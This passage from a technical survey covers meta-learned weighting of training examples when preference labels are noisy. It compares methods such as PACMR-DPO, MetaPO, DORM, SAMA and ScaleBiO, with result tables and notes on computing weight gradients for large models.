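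To guide the network, the method translates prompts into Chinese and back into English. This changes the wording but should keep the meaning, so a good model should prefer the same response either way. The responses stay as they are, because rewriting them could change which one is better. Every ten training steps, the program updates the network as follows:

1. Make a lookahead step on a batch of noisy pairs with their current weights.
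2. Draw 64 more pairs from the noisy data and ignore their labels. For each one, compute the probability $p$ that the trial model prefers response A to response B.
3. If $p$ is at least 0.6, give the pair the *pseudo-label* A, meaning a label that comes from the model itself. If $p$ is at most 0.4, the pseudo-label is B. Skip all other pairs.
4. Compute the same probability $p'$ with the translated prompt. The guiding loss is $-\log p'$ for pseudo-label A and $-\log(1-p')$ for B.
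5. Move the network's parameters in the direction that lowers the average guiding loss after the lookahead, treating the pseudo-labels as fixed.

As in Meta-Weight-Net, the last step raises the weights of pairs whose gradients align with the gradient of the guiding loss. The program estimates these alignments with central differences instead of differentiating through the lookahead.

The confidence threshold of 0.6 removes pairs on which the model has no clear preference. DPO's $\beta$ is 0.1 in these experiments, so a pair passes only after training has changed the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by a factor of about 58 relative to the reference model. At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so every $p$ is 0.5 and no pair passes. The model must learn something from the noisy labels before any pair can guide the network.

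### When the model is consistently wrong

The consistency test can help detect randomly flipped preference labels because they push the model towards giving the two responses in a pair equal probability. Giving the flipped pairs less weight makes the model's predictions more confident under both wordings, which lowers the guiding loss.

But the loss also falls when the model becomes more confident in a wrong preference. If $p$ and $p'$ are both 0.7, the model is consistent and the loss is 0.36. If both rise to 0.9, the loss drops to 0.11, whether or not the preferred response is better. A model that has learned to favour long answers will favour them under either wording, because the translation doesn't change the answers.

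Qu and colleagues tested the pseudo-labels with a model trained on data without added flips. Translating the prompt changed the model's preference probabilities by an average of about 8 percentage points on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with summaries, and about 5 points on HH-RLHF. The table gives results at three thresholds. "Accuracy" is the share of pseudo-labels that match the published label, and "same direction" is the share of pairs on which the model preferred the same response after translation.

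| Data and threshold | Pairs kept | Accuracy | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 0.55 | 85.3% | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| TL;DR, 0.60 | 70.9% | 82.7% | 94.1% |
| TL;DR, 0.70 | 45.2% | 88.1% | 97.8% |
| HH, 0.55 | 76.7% | 71.5% | 94.6% |
| HH, 0.60 | 56.3% | 75.6% | 97.2% |
| HH, 0.70 | 27.7% | 83.6% | 98.5% |

Raising the threshold makes the pseudo-labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. The test also misses most errors. On HH at a threshold of 0.60, 24.4% of the pseudo-labels contradicted the published label, but the translation changed the model's preference for only 2.8% of pairs. At least 88% of the contradicting pseudo-labels passed the test, as did at least 65% on TL;DR. Some of these contradictions may be due to mistakes in the published labels, but a model trained on 40% flipped labels would probably produce worse pseudo-labels than this one did.

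### Results with random flips

Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on about 93,000 TL;DR pairs and 152,000 HH pairs, after randomly swapping the two responses in 20%, 30% or 40% of the pairs. They used LoRA and made one pass through the data. For 800 test prompts per dataset, GPT-5.1 compared each method's answer with the answer from a model trained by ordinary DPO. It judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties.

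The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won against DPO. Two rows are variants of PACMR-DPO. The fixed rule uses $\sigma(u)$ as the weight throughout, and the clean-guided version replaces the consistency test with the DPO loss on a small clean set.

| Method | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 30% | TL;DR, 40% | HH, 20% | HH, 30% | HH, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 45.4 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 44.5 | 49.9 | 41.4 |
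| Dr. DPO | 55.4 | 60.9 | 49.6 | 60.5 | 60.6 | 39.9 |
| Fixed rule | 55.0 | 61.5 | 49.4 | 62.6 | 63.9 | 37.5 |
| Clean-guided | 52.8 | 61.9 | 62.6 | 58.9 | 73.4 | 39.0 |
| PACMR-DPO | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 | 40.6 |

Many comparisons were ties, so a win rate below 50% can still be a good result. On HH with 40% flips, PACMR-DPO won 41% of the comparisons and lost 17%. cDPO, which smooths the labels, won 11 to 19% and lost more often than it won, as expected from a correction that increases the shift. PACMR-DPO also did well against rDPO, even though rDPO received the exact flip rate, which a developer would not know.

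With 800 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so differences of less than about five points between methods may be due to chance. PACMR-DPO beat both rDPO and Dr. DPO by more than that in three of the six settings and was close to the better of the two in the other three. The actual uncertainty is larger, because Qu and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed.

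The results also depend on the choice of threshold. On TL;DR with 20% flips, the win rate was 54.6% at a threshold of 0.55, 61.6% at 0.60 and 50.9% at 0.70, so PACMR-DPO beat Dr. DPO only at 0.60. Qu and colleagues chose 0.60 after comparing these win rates, which may have made the main results look somewhat better. The leads on TL;DR with 40% flips and on HH with 30% flips hold at all three thresholds.

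### How much the learning contributes

The fixed rule and Dr. DPO at its default setting are almost the same method, because their weights differ only by a common factor in each batch. Their win rates should therefore be nearly equal, and on TL;DR they differed by at most 0.6 points. On HH they differed by 2.1 to 3.3 points, which gives a rough idea of how much win rates vary for reasons unrelated to the method.

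Learned weights beat the fixed rule by 7 to 12 points in three settings. In the other three, the difference was small, and the fixed rule was slightly ahead on TL;DR with 30% flips.

The average weights show how well the network separated flipped pairs from the rest. The last column, calculated from these averages, gives the flipped pairs' share of the total weight. If all pairs had the same weight, this share would equal the flip rate.

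| Data and flip rate | Mean weight, unflipped | Mean weight, flipped | Flipped share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 0.715 | 0.331 | 10% |
| TL;DR, 30% | 0.687 | 0.391 | 20% |
| TL;DR, 40% | 0.565 | 0.413 | 33% |
| HH, 20% | 0.535 | 0.386 | 15% |
| HH, 30% | 0.542 | 0.402 | 24% |
| HH, 40% | 0.519 | 0.498 | 39% |

On TL;DR with 20% flips, the weights halved the influence of the flipped pairs. On HH, the gap between the average weights of flipped and unflipped pairs shrank from 0.149 at 20% flips to 0.021 at 40%, where the weights were almost useless for telling them apart. PACMR-DPO still won far more comparisons than it lost in that setting, but so did the other methods in the table.

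Win rates were not higher where the weights better separated flipped from unflipped pairs. The highest win rate, 74%, came on HH with 30% flips, where the weights lowered the flipped share only from 30% to 24%. Some of the gain may come from down-weighting pairs that HH's annotators had mislabelled, which count as unflipped here. Weighting by agreement may also help for reasons unrelated to wrong labels.

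### The comparison with clean labels

For the clean-guided version, Qu and colleagues drew 256 pairs from TL;DR and 512 from HH, spread over the datasets' categories. They checked the labels with three language models and reversed a label only if all three marked it wrong. The clean-guided version and PACMR-DPO scored within two points of each other in four of the six settings. In the other two, both with 20% flips, PACMR-DPO scored 6 and 9 points higher.

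This is encouraging for developers who have no clean labels, but the clean sets were a weak baseline. HH has many suspicious labels, and errors on which the three models disagreed stayed in the set. The comparison also lacks a model trained first on the noisy pairs and then on the clean ones, so we cannot tell whether either form of reweighting is worth the effort when clean pairs are available.

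Qu and colleagues added only random swaps as errors, which suit this method particularly well. In both datasets the learned weight mostly rose with $u$, so the network gave more weight to labels that the model agreed with. This helps as long as the model is right more often than the labels. That may not hold if annotators share a bias, and the experiments did not test biased errors.

### Combining several signs of a bad label

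A model's agreement with a label is only one clue to whether the label is right. Li, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself*, give the weighting network three inputs:

- **Perplexity difference.** Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model. If the response labelled worse is much less surprising than the one labelled better, the label may be wrong.
- **DPO loss.** A high loss means that the model has difficulty learning the recorded preference.
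- **Predictive entropy.** This measures how uncertain the model is about each next word.

No single input is enough. Perplexity, for example, is low for an answer that is fluent but false. The network learns how to combine the three inputs by using a lookahead step on a small clean set, as in Meta-Weight-Net. This method therefore needs trusted labels.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on two datasets with up to 40% of the labels flipped. They report higher accuracy than DPO, cDPO, rDPO, Dr. DPO and PerpCorrect at every flip rate. PerpCorrect, a 2024 method, finds and corrects flipped pairs using perplexity differences alone. Accuracy here means how often the trained model favours the better response in a test pair. With 30% flips on a dataset called Golden HH, the versions of the method scored as follows:

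| Inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Entropy only | 84.7% |
| Loss only | 88.4% |
| Perplexity difference only | 95.8% |
| All three | 97.1% |

The perplexity difference is the most important of the three inputs. Adding the loss and the entropy gains only 1.3 points, although this removes almost a third of the remaining errors. In an analysis of the trained network, the perplexity difference influenced the weights about three times as much as the loss and four times as much as the entropy.

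These accuracies are far above the 64% that DPO reached on ordinary HH-RLHF in Wu and colleagues' experiments, because Golden HH is an easier dataset. GPT-4 rewrote its preferred responses, so the two responses in a pair tend to differ in style as well as quality. A measure of how probable a text is under a language model should work unusually well on such data. The method may improve accuracy less when two ordinary chatbot answers differ only in their facts.

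Two further tests used data without artificial flips. Li and colleagues report consistent improvements on WebGPT and Chatbot Arena, where the noise comes from human disagreement. They also ran the method on 10.8 million StackExchange samples, and the extra computation grew linearly with dataset size. The method is therefore practical for very large datasets, but the StackExchange run provides less evidence about how well it identifies bad labels.

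### Using a pair's training history

MetaPO, proposed by Li, Zhou and Zhao (2026) in *Learning Temporally-Aware Sample Weights for Preference Optimization*, is meant to distinguish preference pairs by how the model's predictions for them have changed during training. For example, a model may give the recorded label a probability of 0.8 for two different pairs, when that probability has been steady throughout training for one pair and has swung between 0.2 and 0.9 for the other. Methods that use only the current model must treat the two pairs alike.

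MetaPO tracks three quantities for each pair: the implicit reward difference, how much that difference has varied during training, and how far the model has moved from its reference model on the prompt. Each one enters as both a current value and a moving average, which makes six inputs $s_1,\dots,s_6$. The weight is

$$w=\log\big(1+e^{\,c_1s_1+\dots+c_6s_6+b}\big),$$

so the whole weighting function has only seven parameters. Larger networks did no better.

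Li and colleagues hold out about 3% of the training pairs and use them to update these parameters every 100 steps. The loss for these updates is the DPO loss on the held-out pairs plus a term that favours larger reward differences on pairs the model already ranks correctly. The held-out pairs keep their published labels, so MetaPO needs no specially checked data, but any errors or biases in those labels affect the weights.

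The main comparison is with FocalPO, a 2025 method that weights each pair by a fixed power of the model's probability for the recorded label. When the power is 1, this is the fixed rule from the PACMR-DPO experiments. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three runs, on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. In both benchmarks, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4.

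| Model and benchmark | DPO | FocalPO | MetaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | 18.6 | 20.4 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | 47.5 | 49.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3-70B, AlpacaEval | 52.3 | 54.2 | 55.9 |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 16.4 | 17.1 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 33.1 | 34.6 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3-70B, Arena-Hard | 41.2 | 43.8 | 45.1 |

The gains are small but consistent, though it is less clear that they come from the training history. The 8-billion-parameter model trained for three epochs, and the published algorithm updates a pair's history only when the pair appears in a batch, so each pair has at most three recorded values. No pair has any history during the first epoch, yet MetaPO led DPO by 4.1 points after that epoch and by the same margin after the third.

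An ablation suggests the opposite, since removing the moving averages lowered the AlpacaEval score from 51.6% to 48.1%, close to DPO's 47.5%. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the program also evaluates pairs outside their own batches. One of the paper's examples suggests that it does, because the example follows a single pair at steps 100, 300 and 500, all within the first epoch of about 1,900 steps.

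There is also no direct evidence that MetaPO finds reversed labels, because Li and colleagues did not flip any training labels. If the model's history were held fixed, swapping the responses in a pair would change only two of the six inputs, the reward difference and its average. The amount of variation and the distance from the reference model, which depends only on the prompt, would stay the same. These unchanged inputs can identify ambiguous or unusual pairs, but not which response is better.

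In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for the capital of France, and a flowery paragraph is labeled as better than the answer "Paris". MetaPO gave this pair a weight of 0.27, mainly because the model had moved far from its reference on that prompt. A low weight seems right here, but the same rule would also reduce the influence of correct labels from which the model could learn something new.

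MetaPO beat DPO by 3.2 points on HH-RLHF and by 3.6 points on UltraFeedback, where the labels appear to be much cleaner. This suggests that MetaPO's main benefit is not filtering out wrong labels, which should help most on the noisiest data. Corrupting 10% of the labels in the held-out pairs lowered MetaPO's AlpacaEval score from 51.6% to 50.9%, and corrupting 20% lowered it to 49.8%, the same score FocalPO reached without any held-out pairs.

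### Weighting datasets for a reward model

Reward models can use learned weights too. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on a mixture of five datasets, including human ratings, synthetic conversations and safety examples. The model predicts up to twelve ratings for a response, such as scores for different aspects of quality, and combines them into one number.

DORM first computes a starting weight for each example. It runs the reward model several times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the predictions vary. Let $v_i$ be the variance of the predictions, and let $q_i$ be the distance between their average and the recorded rating, divided by the range of the predictions. The starting weight is

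$$w^0_i=\exp(v_i-\gamma q_i),$$

where $\gamma$ controls the penalty for disagreement. An example gets a high weight if the model is unsure about it, since there may be something to learn, and a low weight if the model confidently contradicts the rating. In a test on 1,000 hard examples and 1,000 with artificially altered ratings, the averages were $v=0.23$ and $q=0.34$ for the hard examples and $v=0.14$ and $q=0.62$ for the altered ones. With $\gamma=1$, those averages give weights of 0.90 and 0.62.

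Bilevel optimisation then refines the weights. The outer objective is the loss on held-out examples plus a penalty for moving away from the starting weights:

$$\min_w\ L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big)+\lambda\sum_i\big(w_i-w^0_i\big)^2.$$

DORM's formulas use a weight for each example, but the experiments use one weight per dataset to save computation, so DORM as tested learns how to mix five datasets. During training, the weight of HelpSteer2, which contains careful human ratings, rose from 0.26 to 0.32. The weight of OpenAssistant2, a set of conversations with human ratings, fell from 0.13 to 0.07, and that of OffsetBias, which is meant to reduce common biases in AI judges, fell from 0.16 to 0.06.

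Zhang and colleagues evaluated a 12-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. The next table shows what each part of the method contributed. The versions without bilevel optimisation used the 3,500 held-out examples as additional training data.

| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.3% |
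| Starting weights only | 86.4% |
| Bilevel optimisation only | 89.1% |
| Both | 90.2% |

Most of the gain came from the bilevel optimisation. More held-out data raised accuracy further. With 50,000 training examples, accuracy was 90.5% with 5,000 held-out examples and 91.5% with 10,000. Doubling the training set to 100,000 while keeping 3,500 held-out examples also gave 91.5%, so adding 6,500 held-out examples helped about as much as adding 50,000 training examples.

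The main result of 90.5% roughly matches those of ArmoRM, which scored 90.4% after training on 585,000 examples, and a model from the InternLM family, which scored 90.2% after training on 2.4 million. But URM reached 89.9% with only 20,000 examples, so learned weights are not the only way to do well with little data. Zhang and colleagues also mention two 8-billion-parameter models that had already reached 93.1% when the paper appeared, with the help of a carefully filtered dataset.

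In a separate test of label noise, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on 50,000 examples and flipped the labels of up to 10,000. DORM used another 10,000 clean examples to guide the weights, while ordinary training added them to the training set.

| Flipped examples | Ordinary training | DORM | DORM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.8% | 69.5% | 2.7 points |
| 5,000 | 64.1% | 67.3% | 3.2 points |
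| 10,000 | 62.0% | 65.6% | 3.6 points |

DORM's lead grew by only 0.9 points as the number of flips rose, so about three quarters of the lead was unrelated to the flips. This is unsurprising if the weights again applied to whole datasets, because such weights can reduce the influence of a dataset with many errors but cannot weight a flipped example differently from an unflipped one in the same dataset.

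The better reward model also improved a language model. Zhang and colleagues used several reward models to label the same 40,000 examples from UltraFeedback, then trained Mistral-7B on each set of labels with DPO. The version trained on DORM's labels won 61.2% of comparisons against the version trained on labels from an ordinarily trained reward model, and 53.2% against the version trained on ArmoRM's labels. A separate reward model scored the answers, so these results depend on how that model scores answers.

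### Adapting to responses that change

Meta-learning can also help when the responses change, even if the labels are correct. A reward model learns from responses that an early version of the language model wrote. As reinforcement learning changes the language model, its new responses look less like those in the preference data, and the reward model gives them increasingly similar scores.

*Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses distribution shift with a method called MetaRM. The current language model writes five new responses to each prompt, which need no labels. MetaRM makes a trial update to the reward model that spreads out its scores for these responses. It then computes the gradient of the usual preference loss at the trial parameters and applies it to the original ones. To first order, this favours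 parameters at which learning from the old preference pairs also helps the reward model distinguish new responses.

The dot product of two gradients also appears in MetaRM, but the method is not designed to find wrong labels. Its trial update spreads the scores apart regardless of which response deserves the higher one. Dou and colleagues alternated between updating the reward model and the language model for several rounds. On harmlessness prompts, the win rate against the model from before reinforcement learning rose from 44% in the first round to 69% in the third, then fell to 64% in the fourth. On summarisation, it peaked at 78% in the fourth round.

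*Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) addresses a similar mismatch for DPO. A small network estimates where new responses from the current model would help most, and assigns weights that balance these responses against the existing pairs. This reduced the cost of labelling new responses by 42%.

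## Computing weight gradients for large models

The formula for the clean loss contains the trained model's parameters but not the example weights. A weight affects the loss only by changing how the model trains, so computing its effect means differentiating through training. With $G$ for the average clean loss, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial w_i}=\nabla G(\theta^*)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial w_i}.$$

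The clean gradient $\nabla G$ takes one ordinary forward and backward pass. The other factor, how every trained parameter responds to a small change in one example's weight, is harder to compute. For 7 billion parameters and 50,000 examples, a table of these responses would have 350 trillion entries. No practical method builds this table, but the methods differ in how much of the training run they take into account and how much they must store.

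### One lookahead step

The estimate by Ren and colleagues that their method triples training time comes from counting passes through the network. A forward pass computes the losses and a backward pass computes the gradients. By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass costs twice as much as a forward pass, so an ordinary training step costs 3 units. One step of reweighting needs:

- a forward and a backward pass on the training batch (3 units)
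- a forward and a backward pass on the clean batch (3 units)
- a backward pass through the lookahead step itself, which takes about as long as a forward pass (1 unit)
- a final backward pass on the weighted loss (2 units)

The total is 9 units, three times the usual cost. A clean batch smaller than the training batch lowers it.

For large models, memory is often the tighter limit. A backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. To differentiate through the lookahead step, the program must also keep the intermediate results of the first backward pass until it has finished processing the clean batch.

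### Several steps and the end of training

*Unrolling* extends the lookahead to $T$ steps. The program trains for $T$ steps with fixed weights, computes the clean gradient at the end and works backwards. Let $H_s$ be the Hessian of the weighted loss at step $s$, the matrix of second derivatives that describes its curvature. Starting from $v_T=\nabla G(\theta_T)$, the program computes

$$v_s=(I-\alpha H_s)\,v_{s+1},\qquad \frac{\partial G}{\partial w_i}=-\alpha\sum_{s=0}^{T-1}v_{s+1}^{\top}\,\nabla f_i(\theta_s).$$

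With $T=1$, no Hessian appears, and the result is the familiar gradient alignment. Each further step adds one Hessian-vector product. Software can compute this product without building the Hessian, using a small multiple of the computation needed for a gradient.

Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* that a simple implementation keeps the intermediate results, parameters and optimiser state for all $T$ steps, so storage grows with every step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that differentiating naively through a whole training run would take terabytes even for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Keeping only the parameters and optimiser state at each step reduces storage, but not enough for a language model. The optimiser Adam stores two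 running averages for each parameter, so one step's state for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 84 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and a thousand steps would take 84 terabytes.

*Implicit differentiation* avoids storing the path by looking only at where training ends. At the minimum of the weighted loss, the weighted gradients sum to zero. They must still sum to zero after a small change in $w_i$, and this condition determines how the parameters move:

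$$\nabla f_i(\theta^*)+H\,\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial w_i}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial G}{\partial w_i}=-\nabla G^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla f_i.$$

This is a gradient alignment corrected for curvature, and the correction can reverse the ranking of two examples. Suppose the loss has curvature 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the clean gradient is $(1,1)$. One example has the gradient $(1,0)$ and a second has $(0,0.1)$. Their plain alignments are 1 and 0.1, but after division by the curvature they are 0.1 and 1. The second example has little effect in one step but much more over a full run, because training moves slowly in the low-curvature direction and every push in that direction helps. One-step methods miss this longer-term effect, another form of short-horizon bias.

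Inverting the Hessian directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. Two standard shortcuts, conjugate gradients and the Neumann series, approximate $H^{-1}\nabla G$ with repeated Hessian-vector products. The Neumann series with $K$ terms gives the same result as unrolling $K$ steps with the model already at its minimum, so it avoids the storage that unrolling needs but still requires much of the computation. Choe, Mehta and colleagues (2023) also object in *Making Scalable Meta Learning Practical* that products computed from small random batches are noisy, which can make training unstable, and that the software for spreading training efficiently over many processors handles only ordinary gradients. Large networks also rarely reach the minimum that the derivation assumes.

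### Alignments from two loss evaluations

For a single lookahead step, there is a way to find all the alignments without second derivatives or a separate gradient for each example. The alignment $a_i$ is the rate at which example $i$'s loss changes when the parameters move along the clean gradient $d$. A program can measure this rate by moving the model a short distance $\tau d$ in each direction and subtracting the two losses:

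$$a_i=d^{\top}\nabla f_i(\theta)\approx\frac{f_i(\theta+\tau d)-f_i(\theta-\tau d)}{2\tau}.$$

This is a *central difference*. The curvature changes both losses equally and cancels in the subtraction, so the remaining error shrinks with $\tau^2$. Two forward passes over the batch give the alignment of every example in it.

In the earlier one-parameter example, the clean gradient at $\theta=0$ was −0.5, so $\tau=0.1$ gives parameter values of −0.05 and 0.05. The loss on the correctly labelled point $(2,+1)$ is 0.744 at the first value and 0.644 at the second, and dividing the difference by 0.2 gives an alignment of 0.5, as before. For the flipped point $(1,-1)$, the losses are 0.668 and 0.718, which gives an alignment of −0.25. The negative alignment shows that the point is mislabelled, because the loss on a mislabelled example falls when the clean loss rises.

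If the distance $\tau$ is too large, the approximation is poor. If it is too small, the two losses differ so little that the 16-bit arithmetic common in language-model training rounds the difference away.

PACMR-DPO, the preference method from *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, uses central differences on Llama-2-7B. Each update of its weighting network needs a lookahead gradient, a gradient of the guiding loss and the two extra forward passes, or about 8 units in the count above. With batches of equal size, updating the network at every training step would make training take about 3.7 times as long as usual. Less frequent updates would add proportionally less time.

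PACMR-DPO also restricts the perturbation to the LoRA parameters. LoRA keeps a model's original weight matrices fixed and adds to each the product of two thin matrices, which are the only parts trained. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, while its two thin matrices have 131,072 in total at the paper's rank of 16, less than 1% as many. The clean gradient, the perturbations and the optimiser's averages all shrink in the same proportion. For the full model, the clean gradient alone would take 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The fixed parameters can be ignored without loss because a training example can't change them, so its alignment depends only on the LoRA parameters.

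### SAMA and adaptive optimisers

Choe and colleagues combine central differences with a shortcut for implicit differentiation. Their method, SAMA, replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which removes the curvature correction from the alignment. Unlike a one-step lookahead, SAMA can measure the alignment after several training steps, so the program can update the weights less often. On a small regression problem with a known exact answer, SAMA's gradient pointed in nearly the right direction. It was slightly less accurate than conjugate gradients, but the solution converged at a similar speed.

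SAMA also accounts for the optimiser. The alignment formula assumes that each update is a multiple of the gradient, but language models usually train with Adam, which divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. A parameter with small gradients can therefore move as far as one with large gradients. SAMA multiplies each parameter's contribution to the alignment by the derivative of its update with respect to its gradient. For Adam this is roughly

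$$a_i\propto\sum_k\frac{d_k\,(\nabla f_i)_k}{\sqrt{v_k}},$$

where $k$ runs over the parameters and $v_k$ is Adam's running average of the squared gradient. Each factor depends on a single parameter, so the correction costs almost nothing. (The exact formula printed in the paper seems to use the same decay rate for both of Adam's averages. At Adam's usual settings, this makes one of its two terms about a hundred times too large.)

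The next table shows how much time and memory these choices require for BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, on the AGNews articles with automatically generated labels. Both are multiples of the values for plain fine-tuning, calculated from the published throughput and memory figures.

| Method | Time | Memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 85.8% |
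| Unrolling | 6.0 | 3.0 | 85.8% |
| Implicit, conjugate gradients | 2.6 | 2.8 | 86.8% |
| Implicit, Neumann series | 2.5 | 2.5 | 86.7% |
| One-step lookahead, central differences | 3.9 | 1.4 | 86.4% |
| SAMA without the Adam correction | 1.2 | 1.3 | 86.6% |
| SAMA | 1.3 | 1.4 | 89.1% |

Central differences saved most of the memory. SAMA's speed probably comes mainly from updating the weights only once every ten steps. SAMA also scales well across processors because it uses only ordinary gradients, and it ran 2.2 times as fast on four processors as on one.

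The Adam correction greatly improved accuracy. On ChemProt, a dataset of relations between chemicals and proteins, accuracy was 57.4% with plain fine-tuning, 60.9% with reweighting but no correction, and 76.9% with corrected reweighting. On Yelp reviews, reweighting without the correction did worse than plain fine-tuning (81.0% against 84.3%), but reweighting with it reached 93.6%.

These gains may not come from the weights alone. At every weight update, SAMA also moves the model itself a short way in the direction that lowers the clean loss. At the published settings, this step has length 1, while an ordinary Adam step has a length of about 0.1. The clean step therefore moves the model about as far as the ten ordinary steps before it could together, so SAMA does a good deal of direct training on the clean set. Zhu and colleagues found that such training beats reweighting on this kind of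 data, but the main accuracy comparison does not include a model trained directly on the clean examples. Choe and colleagues did not test models with more than a billion parameters because they lacked the computing power.

### Two models instead of second derivatives

Penalty methods avoid second derivatives by changing the problem. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleBiO*, bring this approach to language models, building on a 2023 algorithm by Kwon and colleagues. The difficulty in the bilevel problem lies in the condition that $\theta$ must be the trained model for the weights $w$. Three changes remove it:

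1. State the condition as a comparison of losses. A model $\theta$ minimises the weighted loss exactly when $L_w(\theta)-\min_{\tilde\theta}L_w(\tilde\theta)=0$. The left side is never negative.
2. Turn the condition into a penalty of strength $\lambda$, and minimise $G(\theta)+\lambda\big[L_w(\theta)-\min_{\tilde\theta}L_w(\tilde\theta)\big]$ over both $w$ and $\theta$.
3. Treat $\tilde\theta$ as a second model that trains at the same time.

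The objective is then

$$\min_{w,\,\theta}\ \max_{\tilde\theta}\ \ G(\theta)+\lambda\big[L_w(\theta)-L_w(\tilde\theta)\big].$$

The first model, $\theta$, trains on the clean data and the weighted training data together. The second, $\tilde\theta$, trains on the weighted training data alone. Since $L_w$ is a weighted sum of losses, the derivative with respect to $w_i$ is simply $\lambda\,[f_i(\theta)-f_i(\tilde\theta)]$, and the update is

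$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\eta\lambda\,\big[f_i(\tilde\theta)-f_i(\theta)\big],$$

with step size $\eta$. An example gains weight if the model that also saw clean data predicts it better than the model that did not. Apart from training the two models, this needs only forward passes.

The rule agrees with implicit differentiation. When $\lambda$ is large and both models have finished training, their parameters differ by about $-\frac{1}{\lambda}H^{-1}\nabla G$, and the difference between an example's losses under the two models, multiplied by $\lambda$, is close to the curvature-corrected alignment. A central difference shifts the parameters directly along the clean gradient, whereas here the shift results from training and so already includes the curvature correction.

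The two data sources of Das and colleagues make a good test, because a one-step lookahead from a distant starting point gave all the weight to the wrong one. The sources have losses $\theta^2/2$ and $(\theta-1)^2/2$, and the clean loss is $\theta^2/2$, which matches the first source. With equal weights of one half, the second model settles at 0.5. With $\lambda=10$, the first model settles at 0.455, closer to the clean optimum at zero. Its loss is 0.0217 lower than the second model's on the matching source and 0.0238 higher on the other. Subtracting the first model's loss from the second's and multiplying by 10 gives 0.217 for the matching source and −0.238 for the other, close to the exact values of 0.25 and −0.25. The matching source therefore gains weight wherever training started.

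In practice, ScaleBiO updates both models and the weights once per step, instead of training the models to completion before each weight update. It updates only a randomly chosen block of each model's parameters at a time, which reduces the memory needed for the optimiser's averages.

Pan and colleagues prove that the gradient of the original problem becomes small, but the proof assumes that the training loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters and so has a single minimum. A language model's loss has many minima, so two models can end up with different parameters for reasons unrelated to the clean data, and their losses on an example then differ for those reasons too. Even under the assumption, the guaranteed rate is slow, because halving the size of the gradient takes 128 times as many steps.

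### ScaleBiO's experiments

Pan and colleagues list ten earlier bilevel methods with the largest model each had been tested on. Five had been tested only on models with fewer than a million parameters, and the largest model for any of the ten had 1.5 billion. Their own method, ScaleBiO, handled a 32-billion-parameter model on a single machine with eight H100 processors. This was possible partly because ScaleBiO learns one weight per data source instead of one per example. Each weight is the share of the training data drawn from that source.

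Three small experiments used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In one, the training data combined 1,000 intact examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, and 9,000 examples in which a full stop replaced the whole answer. Guided by another 1,000 intact examples, ScaleBiO reduced the weight of the damaged source almost to zero, although it made up 90% of the data.

That is the right result, but the intact and damaged examples came in separate groups, so the program only had to learn which group to drop. Real malformed examples are mixed in with good ones, and weights set per source, like DORM's, cannot target them individually.

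In the second experiment, the training data were half English and half Chinese, but the learned weights came close to the guiding set's 6:4 split of Chinese to English. In the third, the guiding set contained answers written by GPT-4, and ScaleBiO gave more weight to the matching source, 1,000 GPT-4 answers, than to 9,000 answers from a weaker model to the same kind of instructions.

For mathematics, ScaleBiO learned weights for ten sources and used them to draw 20,000 training examples. The table shows percent accuracy on two problem sets, GSM8K and the harder MATH. LESS selects examples by comparing their gradients with those of target examples, and RHO-LOSS selects them by comparing their losses under two models.

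| Model and test | Equal weights | LESS | RHO-LOSS | ScaleBiO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 53.6 | 52.5 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 65.0 | 71.6 | 70.7 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 56.3 | 57.9 | 56.9 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 14.2 | 14.0 | 13.6 | 15.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B, MATH | 36.7 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 41.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH | 24.8 | 28.3 | 25.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, GSM8K | 78.1 | out of memory | out of memory | 87.1 |
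| Qwen-2.5-32B, MATH | 54.0 | out of memory | out of memory | 59.8 |

ScaleBiO came first in every row. At 32 billion parameters, it was compared only with equal weighting because the other two methods ran out of memory. With the smaller models, it beat the better of those two methods by 1.1 to 2.8 points. The guiding set closely resembled the tests because it included problems from GSM8K and from a collection of competition problems, but the other methods could use the same examples.

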